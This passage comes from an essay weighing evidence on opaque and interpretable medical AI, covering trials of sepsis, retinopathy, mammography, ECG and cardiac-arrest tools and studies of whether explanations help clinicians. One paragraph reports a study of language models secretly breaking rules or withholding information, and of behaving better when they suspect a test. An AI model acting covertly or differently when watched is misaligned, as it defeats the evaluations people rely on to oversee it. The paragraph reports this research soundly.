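*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study, also used records from Michigan and varied the point at which it stopped counting the model's predictions. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. Much of the model's apparent skill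 seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. This too was a test of outputs, but the researchers had to think of dividing the predictions by when they were made.

The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model, changing the definition of when sepsis begins and reducing the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic had also begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients should make the scores fit a hospital better, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the version running at another.

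### What further testing cannot reach

Even a hospital that tests early and in several places can still miss some failures, such as those in small groups of patients. If a tool makes no mistakes on n patients, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 patients without a mistake. If only one patient in 2,000 has a particular condition, the hospital would need records from about 600,000 patients to find 300 who have it. Small numbers also limited the Indiana test, which had only 39 cases of pneumonia. At one setting, the network trained on both collections caught 38 of them, but its true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 87% to nearly 100%.

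People can read a model without testing it on patients, so they can raise questions about groups too small to test, but they may not be able to answer them from the model alone. Caruana and colleagues saw that the risk of death their model predicted jumped at age 67 and again at 86. They suggested that the first jump might reflect changes in insurance or activity after retirement, and that the second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also have been an accident of the data.

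Tests can't cover changes that haven't happened yet. Hatherley's examples include new record-keeping software that formats the same information differently, wealthier people moving into a poor area, and a celebrity's illness sending many more people to the doctor with the same worry. Updating the model can help, but it may also introduce new errors.

An interpretable model can reveal a risk that no past result could. Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd shape in the curve for heart rate and checked the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No recorded values fell between 40 and 120. The model could do well on every test that used these records. But if the hospital began to enter real heart rates, most patients would have values absent from the model's training data. Someone looking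 at the curve could foresee this before the software changed.

The hardest problem to fix is a test that measures the wrong thing. Zech and colleagues labelled their Mount Sinai X-rays using a program that classified radiologists' reports and had been trained on 405 hand-labelled examples. The program labelled an X-ray positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network could score well against such labels by predicting when a cautious radiologist would mention pneumonia. An X-ray alone can't establish that a patient has pneumonia anyway, because doctors also use symptoms to make the diagnosis. In the asthma case, the records of deaths were accurate, but death under existing care was a poor measure of who needed care. If every hospital uses the same poor measure, testing at more hospitals will produce more agreement without revealing the problem.

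These flaws don't make an opaque model worse than an interpretable one with the same label and the same few patients, and both would pass the same flawed test. But a person reading the interpretable model might notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk and ask why.

### How regulators' evidence compares

London's defence of black boxes assumes tests on varied patients, a prospective trial and continued auditing. The published evidence for most medical AI devices falls well short of that. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, which test a device on data that had already been collected. For 93, the summaries did not report an evaluation at more than one site.

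Later figures are little better. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices and found a reported study of clinical performance for only 505. Of these studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women. Companies may have done tests that the summaries leave out, but a hospital can't rely on results it hasn't seen. Not every device needs a randomised trial, since some only sharpen an image or measure an organ.

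Monitoring after approval depends heavily on companies and hospitals noticing faults and reporting them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation accounted for a large share of them. Because recalls depend on somebody noticing a fault, a gradual loss of accuracy among one group of patients is much less likely to lead to one. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

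People who defend validation are therefore often defending tests that nobody has reported doing. This doesn't show that good testing would fail, but a hospital can't use London's argument to justify buying a device that has had only the weaker kind of testing.

### Systems that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system will behave in use as it did under test, but a general-purpose AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of training models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that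 the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model takes a situation to be real. A fixed image classifier like CheXNet avoids this problem because it gives the same output for the same X-ray whether a researcher or a hospital supplies it, though it can still fail in use if the hospital's X-rays differ from those in the test.

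## What happens when opaque tools are used in practice

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard replied to London that an accurate tool may not help patients if doctors ignore it, and trials can test this. A tool's effect depends largely on its role. Some tools make the decision themselves, and experts see only the cases the tool refers to them. Some sort cases so that experts can spend more time on the riskiest. Others only give advice, which the doctor or dispatcher may ignore.

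### Eye tests without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find it early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect the condition from photographs without a clinician reading them. It was the first AI system the agency had authorised to make a diagnosis on its own.

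It relied partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The team, which included people from the program's maker, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff photographed their eyes after four hours of training, and the program reported whether each person had more than mild retinopathy. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded.

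The researchers could compare the two verdicts for 819 people. The program detected 173 of the 198 who had the condition (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). Both rates beat the targets the researchers had set in advance. An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. The trial was harder, partly because clinic staff took the photographs and partly because the Wisconsin graders' images showed more of each retina than the program's did.

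An eye specialist examines everyone the program refers, so the 65 false alarms would have led to an extra appointment but not to unnecessary treatment. Missed cases are harder to correct, because the 25 people the program missed would have gone home reassured, and normally nobody would have looked at their eyes again for a year. The program did catch every case of the most severe retinopathy. But it checks only for retinopathy, and it did not refer six of the eleven people who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye doctor might have noticed.

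This trial is weaker support for black boxes than it first appears. The researchers measured the program's accuracy but didn't measure whether patients kept their sight. The program also isn't a pure black box, because it has separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their results. Most of the detectors are deep networks, so the program resembles the partly interpretable systems that Rudin describes.

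The best argument for such a program is that many people otherwise get no test at all. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have retinopathy. A specialist who never makes a mistake but sees only half of the 1,000 would find about 100 cases. A test that detects 87% of cases, given to all 1,000 at their usual clinic, would find 174. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a later randomised trial, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye test to 100%. People the program refers still have to see a specialist before they benefit.

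*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, according to its manufacturer. Rival systems have followed, including AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of AEYE-DS in over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, and they too compared the program with expert readers.

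Driverless cars also make decisions without an expert checking them, and Elizabeth Holm expected them to eventually become safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that over about 57 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar streets. However, the company's own researchers made the comparison, and it covered only Waymo's cars on city streets, not motorways. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver would have a better record than that average. Deaths are too rare for 57 million miles to show much about the death rate. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance. A fleet would have to drive about 250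 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its death rate was below the human one.

### Sorting mammograms

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a program that sorts mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening, as The ASCO Post reports in *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial. Radiologists made the final decision about each woman, so they could overrule the score and the marks.

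Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with earlier results from the trial, using figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
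| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, or roughly 112 for every 100 women instead of 200.

Interval cancers are the most informative result. Gommers and colleagues define them as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared later. The researchers designed the trial to show that interval cancers would not become appreciably more common with AI, and the results showed this. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the true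 effect could plausibly have been anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The gain in cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. The AI group had about 74 more of these than it would have had at the standard rate, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and led only to unnecessary treatment. The sensitivity in the table can't be used to tell these cases apart, because every cancer found at screening raises it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, treats the extra cancers as a sign of benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but as Sánchez points out, the researchers measured neither overdiagnosis nor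 deaths from breast cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial is still strong evidence for one of Elizabeth Holm's examples, the use of AI to read mammograms. She said in 2019 that this was uncontroversial partly because a doctor checks the answer. In the trial, AI replaced much of the second reader's work, and patients seem to have been no worse off.

The remaining radiologist was still needed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a screening program on past mammograms. Version 1.7, used in MASAI, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. About one in eight therefore scored 9 or less. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read those mammograms, and she would have missed the cancers if she had taken the low score as an all-clear.

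### Warnings from heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) describes a trial of an AI system that uses ECGs to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. Researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to usual care or to care in which the physician received the AI's report and a warning if the patient was at high risk. The physicians decided how to respond.

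In the AI group, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the other group, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction occurred mainly among patients whose ECGs the system had rated high-risk, which is where we would expect it if the warnings were responsible. Their death rate was 31% lower (plausible range 10 to 47%) than that of similar patients whose doctors got no warning.

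The result is unusual because the researchers counted deaths. The cardiologist Eric Topol and his colleagues had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI. None had been designed mainly to test whether fewer patients died, Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. Most measured earlier outcomes, such as the detection of polyps.

A doctor who receives a warning of this kind learns that a patient is in danger, but she has to examine the patient to find out what is wrong and which treatment would help. The trial therefore suggests that an opaque warning can save lives when a competent person has the time to investigate it.

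The trial took place at only two hospitals, both in Taiwan, and other hospitals may not see the same benefit. The researchers also randomised patients rather than doctors, so the same physician could have had patients in both groups. If warnings led her to spend more time with one group and less with the other, some of the difference could have come from worse care in the comparison group. There is no evidence that this happened, but a trial that randomised whole wards or hospitals could rule it out.

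Another randomised trial, of 43,234 patients in Taiwan, used ECG alerts to detect a type of heart attack that requires urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that emergency department patients received that treatment a median of 82 minutes after arrival with the alerts and 96 minutes without them. Here the alert pointed to a specific diagnosis with an established treatment, so doctors knew what to do next.

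### The Copenhagen emergency calls

The Copenhagen system for recognising cardiac arrests also advises people, but with much less success. It alerts dispatchers, who can then send help and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the system on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then used it on 169,049 live calls.

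| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, recorded calls | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Sensitivity, live calls | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity, recorded calls | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Specificity, live calls | 97.4% | 99.6% |

For the trial, the researchers showed dispatchers the alert in a random half of the calls the model flagged and hid it in the rest. After removing false alerts and other ineligible calls, they had 654 cardiac arrests to compare. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Distribution shift can't explain this result, because the model was as accurate on live calls as it had been on recordings.

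Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after it appeared. Those in the other group recognised it about 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. The dispatchers who saw the alert seem to have acted much as they would have without it.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent emergency ambulances to 1,519 more calls, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would accept those extra ambulance trips for a chance to restart someone's heart, as long as ambulances are available.

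### Why the alerts changed so little

One explanation is opacity. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined the Copenhagen system in a series of workshops. The group included Sune Holm and two of the people who had introduced the system. The group points out that the system didn't show which words had triggered an alert or how certain it was. A dispatcher who disagreed could only obey or ignore it, without being able to weigh its reasons against her own. They think highlighting the relevant words could make the tool more like a second dispatcher.

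They also argue that any opaque tool that gives advice needs a successful trial to show that it deserves trust, but that the trial will fail unless people already trust the tool enough to use it.

False alarms are another possible reason. Of the 2,581 flagged calls in the group where dispatchers could see alerts, 2,122 (82%) were not confirmed cardiac arrests. A dispatcher who has found four out of five alerts wrong may reasonably stop giving them much attention, whether or not she understands how the system works. Blomberg and colleagues call for better specificity and say that, in hindsight, they should have given dispatchers more training in how to respond.

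The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged. The alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, even if dispatchers had followed every one. Based on the numbers of arrests recognised, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. A modest benefit is still possible, though the similar reaction times count against it.

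The trial did not test which of these explanations is right. Every dispatcher in the alert group had the same training and got the same unexplained alerts from a model with the same rate of false alarms. Hildt notes that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the system. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning dispatchers to receive plain alerts, alerts with the key words highlighted, or plain alerts after better training.

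The ECG trial suggests that opacity alone doesn't make people ignore a tool. But a lack of explanation might matter more when people have less chance to check the advice in other ways. A hospital doctor who receives a warning may have hours to examine the patient and order tests, while a dispatcher has seconds and can't see the patient.

A trial of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, shows the same gap between a tool's ability and its usefulness. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It could explain its reasoning in fluent language, so a lack of explanations can't be what held the doctors back.

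Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot a program has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the mammography and GPT-4 results. It fits the Copenhagen results less well, because dispatchers were supposed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which takes only a few seconds. Sánchez presents the idea as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

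### When people trust a tool too much

Sorting has the best evidence of the three uses, because the MASAI researchers followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Results for tools that advise range from fewer deaths in Taiwan to almost no effect in Copenhagen. The evidence for tools that decide is mainly comparisons with experts' readings.

Ignoring a tool does the most harm when the tool only gives advice, because all its benefit depends on somebody's response. But doctors would often have been right to ignore Epic's sepsis model, since most of its alerts were false. Too much trust is more dangerous when a tool makes decisions or sorts cases, because fewer people look at the cases it labels safe. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have overruled it.

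Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestions correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers.

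These figures are alarming, but the fake system was wrong far more often than a real one would be. If a real system gave wrong suggestions for 2% of mammograms, a drop of the same size on those cases would lower a very experienced reader's overall accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. Correct suggestions on the other 98% might more than make up for it. The readers also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patients.

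A tool can mislead people by missing something as well as by giving wrong advice. In another study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Robbins had the same worry about emergency calls. In the Copenhagen recordings, dispatchers had recognised ten arrests that the model missed, and those patients would have been at risk if the dispatchers had relied on the model.

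The MASAI results provide some reassurance about over-trust in AI when reading mammograms. If radiologists had often read less carefully because of a low score or an unmarked image, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group, and they were not. Laboratory experiments can show that over-trust is possible, but a trial like this is needed to tell whether its harms outweigh the benefits of AI in normal work.

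This weakness is not limited to black boxes. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Training may not prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less well when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. But no untrained physicians took part, so the course might still have helped.

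### Skills after doctors come to rely on AI

A doctor can overrule a machine only if she can still do the task without it. The main evidence that this ability may decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Programs that mark possible growths on the screen help doctors find more adenomas. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used such a program and in 40.4% when they did not.

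To find out what happened when the program was switched off, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

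The study is only an early warning. It did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or become less attentive, or whether they would have recovered after a few weeks without the program.

Even if the decline is real, AI could still help patients overall. Suppose a clinic gained 14.4 percentage points whenever it used the program and lost 6 whenever it did not. These figures come from different studies, so this is only an illustration. The clinic would find more adenomas than before if it used the program for at least 30% of its patients. The loss would fall entirely on the patients examined without the program, including those who came in while it was out of order.

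Such a failure happened in Copenhagen, where the servers were too small for the job and the model missed a quarter of all calls during the trial. This did little harm because the dispatchers had never come to depend on the model. A hospital whose staff do rely on an AI tool would need to have them keep practising without it and measure how well they do.

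## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can persuade a doctor to follow a model's good advice or help her notice its bad advice. The second benefit matters more if the doctor is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. An explanation that made every output more convincing would make her more likely to follow both good and bad advice, without helping her tell them apart.

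### The sceptical case

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should not require explanations of medical black boxes. They object only to post hoc explanations, not to interpretable models. Post hoc explanations usually come from a second, simpler model, which can't match the black box perfectly, because if it did, clinicians could use it instead.

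A doctor who reads plausible reasons may feel she understands the network when she doesn't. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". They think it can make doctors overconfident, because people tend to fit such reasons into misleading stories.

An explanation can also change when the image and the prediction hardly do. Suppose a technician takes two nearly identical X-rays of the same patient. The network gives a probability of 0.9 both times, but the explanation highlights the lower left lung the first time and the edge of the heart the second. The network may have switched clues, or the explanation method may be unstable, and the doctor can't tell which.

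Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations help establish what went wrong after a mistake. An approximate account of the calculation may mislead investigators, and many systems link several black boxes. If there are three, and each explanation has an independent 90% chance of being right, all three will be right only about 73% of the time.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanation methods can help people study a model's behaviour across many cases, but doubt that these methods help with decisions about one patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often can't judge whether the explanation of a single output makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead.

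### What a heat map leaves out

Suppose a neural network predicts kidney disease from an abdominal scan, and its heat map has a bright patch over the left kidney. The doctor notices the kidney's unusual outline and assumes that the network responded to it. Cinà and colleagues, who also use a kidney example, point out that she can't know this, because she has no access to the patterns the network has learned. The same pixels also contain the tissue's texture, a brightness that depends on the scanner's settings, and perhaps a mark that a technician made while measuring the organ. A network that relied on any of these could produce the same bright patch.

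A doctor can spot a problem when the highlighted patch is in the wrong place, such as over a hospital's label, but a patch in the right place is much weaker evidence that the network used the right clue.

Heat maps often fail even to highlight the right place. In 2022 Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team had used heat maps to illustrate CheXNet, joined Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and others in publishing a test of how well seven heat-map methods located signs of ten common conditions on chest X-rays. The methods consistently did worse than radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. The Decoder quotes Rajpurkar as calling the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". His team suspected that the maps did poorly partly because they were coarse. A typical map had 14 by 14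 cells, which the software stretched over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide.

This test compares the maps with radiologists' judgment, not with the network's calculation. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the presence of a chest tube, an accurate map should highlight the tube and would therefore score badly.

Other researchers have tested whether explanations correctly describe the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues about popular methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The proof shows that people who use these methods to work out how a network behaves will sometimes do no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that methods designed for a specific question can be much more reliable.

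### Accurate and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and lab results, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with accurate AI predictions and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. *The Hospitalist* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

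Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Accurate predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points on their own and 4.4 points with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and 9.1 points with explanations, but the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were responding to irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have alerted the clinicians to the bias, but they may not have understood what a highlighted bone implied, or may have dismissed it as the usual imprecision of such images.

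*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them. But that figure measures the harm done by biased predictions, which explanations did not increase. The experiment is good evidence that these explanations failed to protect against biased predictions, but not that they made decisions worse.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each of several kinds of explanation. About half trusted the incorrect diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most wrong answers. Even with the best combination, a box around the suspicious area and a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were wrong and 20% were partly wrong. The AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a hospital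 would accept, so these rates don't predict errors in normal use.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, including another system's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained image networks to diagnose skin conditions and had the language model GPT-4V write reasons for their predictions. GPT-4V took no part in the networks' calculations, so its reasons could support a prediction but could not show how a network had reached it. When a network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. The signs it named were rarely invented, but they were often faint or ambiguous.

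In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were harmless or cancerous, once with the network's prediction and once without it. Each person saw 12 images, and the network was right about ten of them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Network right | Network wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
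| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with showing only the prediction and its confidence, adding written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the network was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Both effects were the largest of any type of explanation. Written reasons would therefore improve overall accuracy if the network was right more than about 58% of the time, even though they don't help people spot its mistakes. Someone who always followed the network would have been right 83% of the time, compared with about 77% for people who read the reasons. If following the network is what improves accuracy, people can do that without an explanation.

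The second experiment asked 153 primary care doctors to name a skin condition from a photograph. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not mislead them, and that they did best with the prediction alone. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. That is plausible, but the task was also much harder. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

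Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern among 257 medical students in China. The students were asked to choose the right drug for patients in 15 written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Adding GPT-4o's reasons to the advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, an average gain of 3.3 points. When the advice was wrong, the reasons also made the students more certain of their answers.

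Khanna and colleagues also varied whether GPT-4o recommended one drug or gave probabilities for two. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities, compared with 3.1 points with a single recommendation. The researchers think convincing explanations made participants overconfident despite the stated uncertainty. They attribute the overall pattern to language models' ability to write equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers, an ability their analysis assumes.

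Written explanations didn't always make people worse at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved overall results by two to four points because participants accepted correct advice more often.

### Where explanations have helped

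*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the clearest benefit. The average of sensitivity and specificity among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists could compare an explanation with what they saw in the image, whereas people without training had little basis for checking GPT-4V's reasons.

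A study can also find a benefit because of how researchers choose the cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have looked helpful. The experiment can't show whether the explanations would have helped them reject wrong advice.

The measured benefit of explanations also depends on what they are compared with. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that directly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. Almost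 all the improvement came from the predictions, and the 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

In a live trial in an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. Copenhagen's dispatchers had responded similarly to alerts without explanations, so adding an explanation doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to a prediction.

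Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, and both used designs meant to prevent overreliance, such as showing contrasting explanations. In another, clinicians followed 86% of the AI advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The evidence from all 51 studies is also weak, because the median study had ten clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated most as having a high risk of bias.

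Reviews that look only at performance reach similar conclusions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The review also describes two studies in which explanations acted as a safeguard by lowering clinicians' trust in the AI when its advice was incorrect.

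Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in medical and other tasks. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than with the same kind of advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that list important features, show similar examples or describe what would change the output.

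Feedback may matter more than the form of the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. When participants learned whether their answers had been right, explanations were associated with people and AI together outperforming the better of the two alone. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse teamwork. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, people plausibly need to see explanations succeed and fail to learn when to believe them. A radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a cancer, so a hospital would probably have to provide feedback by training her on old cases with known outcomes.

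### The defence of approximate explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations only approximate how a black box works. It argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

Functional understanding here means a working knowledge of how a system behaves. A doctor who has read many explanations of dose-AI, the imaginary chemotherapy system, might learn that it lowers the dose for patients with weak kidneys but does not account for their other medicines. She would then know to intervene when another medicine mattered. The explanations would not need to describe the calculation exactly, as long as they were right about the patterns she relied on.

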